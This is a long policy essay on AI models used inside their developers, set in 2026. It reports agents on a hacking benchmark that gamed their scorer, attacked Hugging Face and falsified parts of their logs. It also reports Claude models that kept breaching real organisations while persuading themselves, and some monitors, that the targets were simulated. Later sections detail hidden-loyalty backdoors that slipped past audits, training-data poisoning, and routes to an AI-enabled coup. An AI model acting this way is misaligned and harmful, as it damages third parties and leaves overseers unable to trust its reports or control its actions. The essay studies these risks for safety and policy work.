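On 8 July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

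These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the benchmark, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. On 11 July this led them to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

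No outsider was using these agents, and nobody at OpenAI had asked them to attack a real company, so the attack shows that a system without customers can harm others besides its owner. It also shows that a flaw in one test can affect many agents at once. Only a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched took part in the attack, but that isn't very reassuring, because most of the others may never have found the message board.

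METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A company that supervises its agents by reading their logs can't assume that the logs are complete or accurate.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had over a thousand transcripts, far more text than they could read, and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate. Earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure were out of scope. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It says that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands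 by its conclusions.

The investigation therefore gives a fairly trustworthy account of what the agents did in one week, but not of why OpenAI's training produced agents that would do it. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into root causes, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, and into whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

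### Anthropic's four breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In each case Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests had left the machines online. In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed.

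| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
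| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's infrastructure | Talked itself into believing that everything was simulated |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

The first three cases involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic initially reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The earliest case dated from April, but Anthropic didn't find any of the three until late July. The two organisations it managed to contact hadn't noticed the breaches. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

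In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way so that they could continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

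The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products, and the company says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks in the first three cases. The same weights were therefore more dangerous in a test that Anthropic thought was isolated than they would have been in a public product. But these were hacking tests in which Anthropic had told the models to attack something, so they are weak evidence of how Claude behaves when it helps with ordinary research. Anthropic also investigated itself, and it revised its main conclusion within weeks. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

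### The case for keeping a model inside

These incidents do not show that releasing the models would have been safer, since a release adds users and can make a model harder to stop. OpenAI could pause its long-running model by telling a limited number of employees to stop using it, and then had time to study the failures before anyone outside the company depended on the model. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so some cautious use must come before wider release.

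A developer can also monitor its own staff and agents more closely than customers would accept. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, so the monitor blocked at least

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{47{,}000} \approx 21{,}000$$

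of them. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 to people, or one in 2,000. The monitors therefore do nearly all the supervision themselves, and they can fail. Anthropic found that its newer monitors for reviewing transcripts after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning persuaded them too that the environment was simulated. Its live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

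The advantages of internal use are greatest when a few people use a model for limited tasks. Once a company relies on tens of thousands of agents for its research, shutting them down stops much of that research, while rivals may continue theirs. The company then has strong reasons to treat a warning sign as a false alarm, and outsiders may not know about the warning sign.

### The case against secrecy

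A company can keep a model internal without hiding its existence or capabilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that a company should not develop AGI in secret. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He thinks secrecy makes loss of control more likely and makes it easier for leaders to use AGI to gain power.

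The argument about loss of control rests largely on how many people can look for mistakes. Suppose each independent expert has a 5% chance of noticing a fatal flaw in a developer's safety plan. The chance that at least one of them notices is

$$1-0.95^{10} \approx 40\% \quad \text{with ten experts, and} \quad 1-0.95^{100} \approx 99\% \quad \text{with a hundred.}$$

Adding independent reviewers raises the chance that at least one will find a flaw, just as adding independent operators raises the chance that at least one will cause a disaster. The reviewers' independence matters because a hundred employees who share the company's assumptions may all overlook the same flaw. Employees also have a financial interest in the company's success. For outsiders to find the flaw, a public announcement alone won't provide enough information.

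The main objection to openness is that it helps rivals and speeds up a race. Kokotajlo used to share this worry, but he now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing even if the American public doesn't, and points out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. His reply is more convincing for states with capable spies than for smaller companies, which could learn a lot from a published method.

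In principle, a developer could disclose its models' capabilities and any serious incidents without explaining how it built the models. METR's work at Anthropic shows why this is difficult. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says the details are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster, but accepts that redacting them makes METR's conclusions harder to check. Giving the evidence to a few trusted outsiders is a reasonable compromise, as long as they have the right, as METR did, to say publicly when a conclusion depends on something they had to leave out.

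### Embedded evaluators and safety cases

Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they would have access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of Anthropic's own employees. Their tasks would include verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and monitoring important measurements. McCandlish says METR's 11-week assessment is separate from this plan but is a good illustration of why the plan is needed.

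An evaluator who is always present could notice a problem as it happens, whereas METR reached OpenAI more than two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. But an evaluator who can only observe and report still depends on the company to act. The company also chooses whom to invite and may be able to end the arrangement, which gives evaluators a reason to soften their criticism.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how much of their AI research companies have automated, whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and whether people can still oversee the work. Anthropic has published one such measurement. In a sample week in July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research, and about 12% of the computing power used for AI-driven research. Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time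 without using much computing power.

Another proposal is to require a safety case before a large training run. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer can't test a new model before training it, so it has to argue from how earlier models behaved and from the controls around the new one. The safety case would explain, for example, what the model could access, who would monitor it and which results would stop the run.

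A safety case would help most with mistakes that someone could check for in advance. One requiring proof that Anthropic's test machines were offline would probably have prevented all four breaches. One based on Anthropic's audits of its models would not have, because those audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

A safety case also needs critical review. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on an employee survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. METR was less critical of the August edition. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had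 already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Legal duties before release

Regulators have mostly focused on products. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that current rules require little disclosure about internal development and use, and that duties begin mainly when a developer releases a system to outsiders. *AI Behind Closed Doors* notes that some experts see internal deployment as a potential loophole, but suggests that some existing frameworks could in theory cover it. How far the laws of California, New York and the EU cover a model used only by its developer's staff depends on what each law counts as deployment, use or placing a product on the market.

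If a legal duty begins at release, a developer can postpone it by delaying the release while continuing to use the model internally. A law could instead apply once a training run uses a certain amount of computing power. This threshold is fairly easy to define, but it would cover some harmless models and miss small dangerous ones. The law could also apply from the first internal use, which is closer to when the risk begins. Regulators would have trouble detecting this use on their own, since there would be no product or customer complaints, so they would depend on the developer, an embedded evaluator or a whistleblower to tell them.

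Lawmakers could also require developers to report serious incidents, whether or not the model has been released. Such a rule would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's breaches, but the reports would have come after the damage was done. The rule would also need to make developers search their records, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. Anthropic's fourth case went unnoticed for about seven months.

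## Exclusive access and the seizure of power

A developer that keeps its strongest model inside the company has abilities that its customers, rivals and government may lack. At present that mostly means faster research. With a much more capable model, the few people who control it might be able to take over a country, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion, far beyond the models available in 2025.

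### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, resign, strike or warn others, which limits a ruler's power even where the law doesn't.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes two kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers take power by force. In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the checks on his power one by one, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. Davidson's main example is Venezuela.

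Davidson's account of military coups draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers rarely want to fight their own side, so most back whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, other soldiers start to believe it and go along with the coup. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the rest would prefer the old government. This tactic seldom works in established democracies, where soldiers expect each other to stay loyal to the constitution. Plotters can also lose power after taking it. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana so unpopular that it eventually handed power back.

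The need for helpers also makes a plot hard to keep secret. Suppose a coup needs 20 people, each with a 10% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If AI can do the work of 17 of them, the chance rises to $0.9^3$, or about 73%.

AI labour could make a ruler less dependent on every group whose cooperation now limits his power. Robots could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and AI officials could enforce laws selectively against the ruler's opponents. A strike achieves little if machines can do the strikers' jobs. Once in power, the ruler could replace his own supporters too. Forethought compares the economic effect to that of oil in some countries, where governments that don't depend on taxing their citizens become less accountable to them.

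Automation could also strengthen the check that soldiers provide by refusing illegal orders. When 10,000 soldiers receive such an order, some will probably obey and others won't, but 10,000 robots running on the same model will probably all do the same thing. If that model reliably refused illegal orders, it would constrain a ruler more than an ordinary army does, so a lot depends on who decides how the model behaves.

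### Three risk factors

Forethought identifies three ways in which advanced AI could make coups easier:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** AI systems in the government or army openly obey one person, even when the orders are illegal.
- **Hidden loyalty.** A system seems to serve its users or the law but secretly works for somebody else, as a human spy would.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people can use capabilities that nobody else has, such as superhuman hacking or political strategy.

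Each can lead to the others. A chief executive whose AI researchers obey only him can order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. With exclusive access to the best model, he can also make the loyalty too subtle for outside auditors to find.

### One route, step by step

The route that starts inside an AI company is the most elaborate. The table compares each of its steps with what AI could do in late 2026.

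| Step | Does the capability exist? |
|---|---|
| 1. AI does nearly all the company's research, so few employees see how it trains a new model | Partly. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August, with people supervising |
| 2. The chief executive has a model without safeguards train a hidden loyalty into its successor | Partly. Researchers have trained narrow loyalties into small models |
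| 3. The new model conceals its loyalty in every test and acts on it in situations that nobody planned for | Not shown |
| 4. It passes the loyalty on to later models and to the military systems they design | Not shown |
| 5. The armed forces replace many soldiers with these systems | No |
| 6. On the executive's order, some of the systems seize key sites and the others don't intervene | No, because it depends on step 5 |

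On the third step, Banerjee and Aarne (*AI Integrity*, 2026) judge that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for someone they secretly serve. The attack on Hugging Face in July makes this a little less reassuring, because hundreds of agents pursued an unauthorised goal together for days. But those agents left a long record of their actions, and they weren't secretly serving anyone.

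The fourth step may be harder than it looks. Davidson expects an automated army to consist of hundreds of different AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment. Someone would have to hide a loyalty in enough of them while contractors reviewed the designs and the armed forces looked for foreign sabotage. The last step is easier. Davidson thinks having 10% of the systems loyal to the plotter might be enough, if the other 90% do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

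Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, raised another obstacle. A model that can hide its loyalty to the chief executive could also hide goals of its own, so an executive who used it to seize power might hand that power to the model. Davidson replied that the company could train the model to pass outsiders' tests and keep better tests for its own use. He accepted that an executive already worried about misaligned AI would hesitate to push it into the army, which makes a reckless executive more dangerous here than a careful one.

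A head of state could skip the second, third and fourth steps by openly demanding that military AI obey him. Davidson puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he calls "very made up". He assumes that two of the necessary steps have a 40% chance each, multiplies these to get 16%, and rounds loosely. The estimate shows how seriously he takes the risk, but it isn't evidence of how likely a coup is.

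### How deployment affects each factor

Exclusive access is strongest with a single-owner system. A company that hosts a model for the public has a commercial reason to share most of what the model can do, although its internal models may be months ahead of its public ones. Publishing a model's weights ends exclusive access to that model.

Forethought expected access to become more concentrated as training costs rose, AI accelerated its own development, and governments took control of the leading projects. The number of capable developers hasn't shrunk yet, and in 2026 the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. But if AI research speeds up, a four-month lag could mean a much larger difference in capability. Access could also narrow inside a company, where a chief executive might demand unmonitored use of the best model and replace the employees who would otherwise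 have used it.

Hidden loyalties can spread through almost any deployment mode. A hosted model reaches all its customers at once, and the provider can change it later or delete the weights to destroy the evidence. An installed copy stays the same, so the customer can keep testing it, but the provider can't easily remove a loyalty that somebody else planted. Publishing the weights is riskiest for someone planting a loyalty, because anyone who keeps a copy can examine it years later with better methods.

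People other than the owner could also plant hidden behavior in a model. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users get past the model's safeguards. This was a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, and much simpler than a loyalty, but one person with no position at DeepSeek was able to plant it.

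Loyalty to one leader matters most in military deployments, where a commander has a legitimate claim to obedience and the developer may not see what the model does. Existing military AI simply follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. If the armed forces removed the operators but kept using AI that simply follows instructions, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order. Davidson thinks a robot army that obeyed only the president would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text rules it out.

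### Restricted cyber models in 2026

The restricted releases of 2026 resemble exclusive access in some ways. Under Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview. The restrictions also did not limit what the company's leaders could do with the model.

It was still far from the situation Forethought fears. Several organisations had access, US government evaluators had tested the model, the public knew it existed, and rivals were close behind. Hacking alone would also be a poor way to take over a country, because the coup by hacking that Forethought describes requires an automated army to hijack. Forethought recommends giving powerful cyber capabilities first to the people who secure critical systems, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

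The 2026 releases are better described as private control over who gets a dangerous capability than as exclusive access. They could become exclusive access if a developer's lead grew to years, if the developer hid what its model could do, or if only a few executives could use the full version.

### Sharing access with several independent bodies

Forethought proposes giving several independent bodies the same capabilities, so that they can watch and oppose each other. Candidates include auditors, government safety institutes, company employees and politicians from every major party. The right amount of sharing depends on the capability. Forethought would make most strategic advice public. It would give access to models that do AI research to employees and auditors, who need equally good tools to find hidden loyalties. It would have several government bodies oversee military capabilities, but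 would not share them widely.

Every new holder could misuse the capability or leak it. But the danger from leaks grows steadily with each new holder, while most of the protection against a coup comes from the first few. Suppose that each holder has a 10% chance of joining a plot, that any holder who doesn't join can stop it, and that each has a 1% chance of leaking the capability to terrorists:

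| Holders | Chance that all join the plot | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 30 | Almost zero | 26% |

With these invented numbers, three holders are far better than one but also better than thirty. This result depends on the holders being independent. Three agencies whose heads all answer to the same president may behave like one, which is a good reason to include the legislature and the opposition. The holders also need some way to act, because an auditor with an excellent model might discover a plot but couldn't stop an army.

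Davidson considers coups a more important problem than AI-assisted bioterrorism, though he says he hasn't compared them in depth. He reasons that many people want more power and some of them will control advanced AI anyway, while very few people want to kill everyone. This supports sharing access with trusted bodies, but it is a weaker argument for publishing a model that could help make a biological weapon, because the few who want to kill everyone could then get it too.

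### Buying from several suppliers

If one company supplies all of an army's AI, a single hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect every weapon. Forethought therefore recommends several suppliers, which must not all use the same company's AI to design their products. Davidson suggests going further by putting two companies' models in each robot, one to control it and another that could shut it down. The companies could also audit each other's models.

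A plotter would then have to corrupt both models, but the army's robots would be less reliable, because either model could stop a robot in the middle of a battle. The suppliers may also be less independent than they look. Anthropic alleges that several rivals trained their models on Claude's answers, and research cited in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) has found that a model can pick up another's traits from data that seems harmless.

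Having several suppliers also lets a leader choose among them. When Anthropic insisted on its last two restrictions, the Department of War turned to OpenAI. OpenAI's agreement also has limits, but a leader who wanted obedient AI could keep looking until some company agreed to provide it. To prevent that, the suppliers would need to share a minimum set of rules that none could waive.

### Audits for hidden loyalties

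Lamerton and Roger tested whether auditors could find a hidden loyalty. They trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. When a user showed extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The training data included conversations about other politicians, and harmless ones about the favoured politician, to teach the models when to behave normally.

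The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it, at most 2.5% of those without the trigger, and at most 1% of those involving a different politician.

The auditors could talk to the model but couldn't examine its weights. They questioned it directly, started its answers for it, and had it write both sides of a conversation, among other methods. None of these exposed the loyalty unless the auditors already knew which politician the model favoured, and even then the best method worked in only 17% of attempts. Knowing what triggered the loyalty didn't help. An automated auditing agent also failed to tell the loyal models from ordinary ones without knowing the politician.

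Checking the training data worked better. A separate AI model rated random samples of training conversations by how worrying they looked, and its highest ratings picked out planted examples even when these made up only about 3% of the data. It became less precise as the share fell. In real training data the share could be far smaller. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If those 250 were hidden among 10 million documents, a random sample of 100 would contain one of them with a probability of about

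$$\frac{100 \times 250}{10{,}000{,}000} = 0.25\%,$$

so the monitor would have to read everything. A hidden loyalty should be somewhat easier to find than a backdoor, however. Lamerton and Roger trained a simple trigger with fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty needed many more.

Their models were small, and the loyalty was narrow. Auditors would have more chances to observe a broader loyalty, but a model capable of sustaining one might also recognise an audit. In other experiments, auditors have had more success at finding hidden objectives when they could examine a model's internal workings. Forethought therefore wants auditors to have the weights, the training data, the code and its change history. A company could also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store it in several places, so that any later tampering could be detected. But the chief executive, whom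 Forethought worries about most, would normally decide what the auditors get to see.

### Rules that bind the AI itself

Developers could train models to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups or plant hidden loyalties. Forethought also suggests that no one person should command enough autonomous weapons to take power, and considers a ban on using them against a country's own citizens. With rules like these, automated soldiers could still provide some of the check that human soldiers do.

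Plots would still be hard to recognise, because lobbying, legal research and the search for software flaws all have honest uses, and the pattern may show only across many sessions. Some refusals would also hinder safety work. Lamerton and Roger had to plant hidden loyalties in models to test whether audits could detect them, and a model that always refused to help with this would have been no use to them. Forethought suggests letting models help with such work if several people approve it or if it is logged for later review.

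The law can also be unclear in a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts may disagree about which orders are legal. Training the AI to defer to a committee would allow the committee to stage a coup. Davidson suggests that the AI could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith, but somebody would still have to define good faith during training.

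AXRP's discussion also raises the opposite worry. The American colonies broke the law when they left Britain, and an army that always enforced existing law would have stopped them. Davidson concedes that strict obedience to the law might lock in too much. People often settle such crises by deciding at the time whom to support, but the designers of an automated army would have made part of that decision years earlier.

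### Whether a leader could remove the checks

Someone powerful enough to stage a coup may also be powerful enough to dismiss auditors, rewrite the AI's rules or cancel a contract. Forethought accepts this, but replies that some checks need another party's consent to remove, and that other powerful people would resist losing their access. It also thinks many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, so even removable checks could prevent many attempts.

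The Anthropic dispute partly tests the first reply. Forethought argued that governments can't change a supplier's terms of service on their own, and the Department couldn't make Anthropic agree to new ones. But it could stop buying from Anthropic. The restrictions made the Department's choice more expensive and very public but didn't prevent it.

The reply about opportunity is more convincing. A leader who has to dismiss auditors and replace suppliers gives people time to notice, and while the army is still mostly human, soldiers can refuse to go along. The same steps would be much safer for the leader once machines had replaced the soldiers. The checks therefore need to be in place before large-scale military automation.

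### Computing hardware as a source of power

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the same model, but people with more chips can run more copies of it. Forethought notes that sharing a model may not be enough if the computing power needed to get the best results from it is concentrated.

Suppose one working copy of a large open model needs 32 chips. The Colossus 1 data centre, with its 220,000 chips, could then run

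$$\frac{220{,}000}{32} \approx 6{,}900 \text{ copies,}$$

while a university with 32 chips could run one. On work that divides neatly into separate pieces, such as searching millions of files for software flaws, the data centre would do in a day what takes the university 19 years. The advantage is smaller when each step depends on the one before, or when the work has to wait for people or physical experiments.

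Whoever owns the hardware also has power over those who rent it. Anthropic, for example, rents Colossus 1 from a competitor, SpaceXAI. A contract limits what the owner can do, but a government could order every data centre in its territory to stop serving a particular customer. A leader who had taken control of the government could do this to journalists, opposition parties or courts that relied on open models, leaving them with only what they could run on their own machines.

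Large data centres are easier to find than copies of weights because they fill whole buildings and use a lot of electricity. Forethought wants AI projects to disclose who is using their computing power and for what, and suggests requiring more people to approve the largest jobs. It also suggests supporting AI development and chip supply in several countries. If different companies and countries owned the large data centres, no single leader could deny an opponent access to all of them.

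## How analysts have compared whole arrangements

Spreading data centres among several owners makes it harder for one leader to cut off opponents, but it also gives thieves more sites to attack and may give more companies a reason to race. Several analysts have tried to weigh such effects together. Most compare factors such as how many organisations develop advanced AI or how much developers publish, rather than deployment modes.

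### One western AGI project or several

The most detailed comparison is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which its publisher, Forethought, labels a rough research note. Davidson and Hadshar, who also worked on the argument about AI-enabled coups, ask whether the United States should merge its AGI projects or shut down all but the leading one. They define one project as a single organisation doing all the pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training a model, so several companies that need a regulator's approval for each large training run would still count as several projects. The comparison is qualitative and covers racing, power concentration and information security.

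A company that fears losing to a rival may neglect safety or refuse to pause. A single project would have no western rival, though its own teams might compete. But regulation could also limit racing between several companies. And competition can push companies towards safety, because they scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. For example, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

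The effect on racing with China is less clear. Pooling American chips could lengthen the US lead, and a country with a long lead can slow down when AI becomes most dangerous without being overtaken. But a merged project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own projects or trying to slow the American one. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause.

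Davidson and Hadshar are most confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no western competitor with the skills and motive to expose its wrongdoing, and less reason to sell its best models. It would also work more closely with the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to six. Lawmakers could require it to share access and submit to checks, but it would share access only as long as the rules required it, whereas a company with rivals has to sell good models to survive.

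A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help with security, but it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier. It could also end up with more people who might leak. In one example from the online discussion of the essay, the government merges three laboratories of 100 employees each and then funds the project's growth to 1,000 employees.

They conclude that the overall effect is very uncertain, but that centralising is probably bad on balance because it concentrates power. They also think how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

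This verdict depends on how bad each risk is relative to the others, which they admit they have not modelled. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many in the field do. They also expect the US government to regulate several companies reasonably well, but doubt that anyone could keep a single project in check. Both could be true, but they acknowledge that a government that runs its own project badly may well regulate others badly too.

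### Replies about security and AI takeover

Some readers replied that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, because a thief needs just one copy of the weights. One put invented numbers on this. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of robbing a single central project. Against three projects he has to divide his effort, so his chance against each is only 33%. His chance of getting at least one copy is still

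$$1-0.67^3 \approx 70\%.$$

Each of the three would have to reduce its own risk to about 21% for the group to be as safe as the central project. A defender of the essay replied that what matters is whether each project is secure enough, and expected that the US government could bring two to five projects up to SL4 and perhaps SL5, the levels meant to stop leading state hackers. If so, the weakest-link problem mostly disappears, but the defender gave no evidence for this expectation.

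Another reader compared each AGI project to a draw from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned systems. If each project has a 5% chance of producing a misaligned system, five independent projects have about a 23% chance of producing at least one. The reader thinks one misaligned system could do more harm than an aligned one could prevent, because people are easy to kill or threaten.

Davidson replied that one good project might instead save everyone. It could find a way to align AI and share it, or prove to the others that ordinary training produces models that scheme. He would rather have five projects of which two have solved alignment than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. His odds show how much depends on what one success or failure does to everybody else:

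| Assumption | Chance of disaster with one project | Chance of disaster with five independent projects |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure causes a disaster | 60% | $1-0.4^5 \approx 99\%$ |
| Any success prevents a disaster | 60% | $0.6^5 \approx 8\%$ |

Projects that use the same methods would tend to succeed or fail together, which would pull both of the five-project figures back towards 60%.

Davidson thinks the more hopeful assumption fits today's AI and that of the next few years, but could stop holding once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. In a later exchange, by which time he had become more worried about racing, he said that two projects are probably better than either one or six. He also agreed with a reader's observation that customers kept using capable models that blatantly lied to them, which makes competition less likely to reward safety.

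A third group of objections is about AI takeover. If an AI seizes control, no human group holds the concentrated power that Davidson and Hadshar worry about, so their main argument matters only if takeover is fairly unlikely. They reply that even people who expect takeover shouldn't assume that centralising would help, because it might make the race with China worse. This is a reasonable defence of their uncertainty, but their tentative verdict also relies on their best guess that the race would probably intensify. They accept that this guess could be wrong, for example if China lacks the chips to compete.

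### From development to deployment

Davidson and Hadshar compare ways of developing AI. The number of developers doesn't determine how they deploy it, since a single project could sell access worldwide and each of six companies could keep its best model for internal use.

The security argument carries over most directly, because each additional site that holds the weights gives thieves another target, no matter who trained the model. The power argument carries over in part, since it concerns who can use advanced AI as well as who builds it. The racing argument carries over least, because companies can race just as hard with internal models as with public ones, although they may rush to release a model in the hope of selling it first.

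They also discuss an arrangement that centralises development and spreads deployment. A single project would do the pre-training and test for catastrophic risks, and the law would ban it from doing anything else. More than five private companies would then fine-tune its models, build products and sell access. The project couldn't charge monopoly prices or use its AI for political lobbying, and western companies wouldn't race to train larger models. But the project would still have the most capable system first, and somebody would have to stop it from using that system secretly. If the companies received the weights and not just remote access, thieves could also steal the weights from any of them.

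Another proposal is to stop the leading developer from getting too far ahead without changing the number of developers. A law could require the leader to offer cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with at least ten times less effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) than its best model. Rivals could then catch up part of the way at any time. Because the rule would reduce power concentration by spreading capable weights, it would be much less suitable for models that can help someone build a biological weapon.

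Competition may also increase public access less than the essay assumes. One reader imagined that a company must spend $10 million before it can sell access to its model. A single seller would earn $100 million. If several companies sell, the price falls to the cost of running the models and each loses its $10 million, so they might all decide not to sell. Hadshar and Davidson's side doubted this would last, since any company could start selling, and the reader agreed that it was unlikely. Today's companies do sell access, but they could still keep their most advanced models for themselves.

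### Control and distribution

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, compares policies by asking whether preventing one disaster makes another more likely. In his July 2026 essay for Windows on Theory, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he imagines that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly and considers five possible reasons: catastrophic misuse, loss of control, concentration of power, a global shift towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" of several smaller problems. He thinks the last is the most likely. The opinions are his own, not OpenAI's.

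Some of these dangers are reasons for more control, such as restricting access to the best models, while others are reasons for wider distribution. Barak thinks neither extreme would work and wants restrictions to target specific, measurable risks. In cybersecurity he leans towards distribution, because AI can help a small hospital install patches and watch its network around the clock. He is less sure about biology, where he sees a model's refusals mainly as a way to gain time for vaccines, early detection and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

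His main proposal for preventing a seizure of power is to give strong AI to the people who oversee the government, including legislators, courts, the press and ordinary citizens. Otherwise the executive branch could use AI to act faster than they can check it. He would rather rely on this than on models that refuse to take part in a power grab. A model on a classified network knows little about what is happening outside and may be unable to recognise a coup, and he doesn't want AI systems deciding for themselves when to leak secrets. AI could still make a good monitor, since it can read huge numbers of documents and its operators can erase its memory afterwards.

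This proposal fills a gap left by refusals, but an overseer needs more than access to a model. A legislator with excellent AI still can't analyse records that the executive won't hand over. The AI also has to be trustworthy. Barak is confident in monitoring because of what he calls "bounded misalignment". He thinks current models fail in ways related to their task and don't secretly work together towards some other goal, so one model can check another.

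The attack on Hugging Face fits this description only partly. Hundreds of agents cooperated, but their goal was apparently related to their tests. Some of Anthropic's monitors would also have accepted a misbehaving model's excuses, so monitoring can fail even when models don't share a secret goal.

Barak also defends iterative deployment, which means releasing each new generation of models widely and learning from how people use it. He argues that if a model is reliable enough for national security work or for training its successor, its developer should also be able to make it safe for the public. He adds that failures in closed settings are more likely to go unnoticed. This second point is well supported, since Anthropic's breaches went unnoticed for months. The first is weaker, because a model can be safe with a few vetted employees and dangerous with a billion users, some of whom want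 to cause harm. Barak accepts that the two settings face different attacks, but he responds that monitoring deters people. He says a North Korean intelligence officer, for example, might risk a refusal but not the exposure of his whole plan. Yet the people behind the chikungunya platform came back within days of being caught, so detection deters only people who have something to lose from it.

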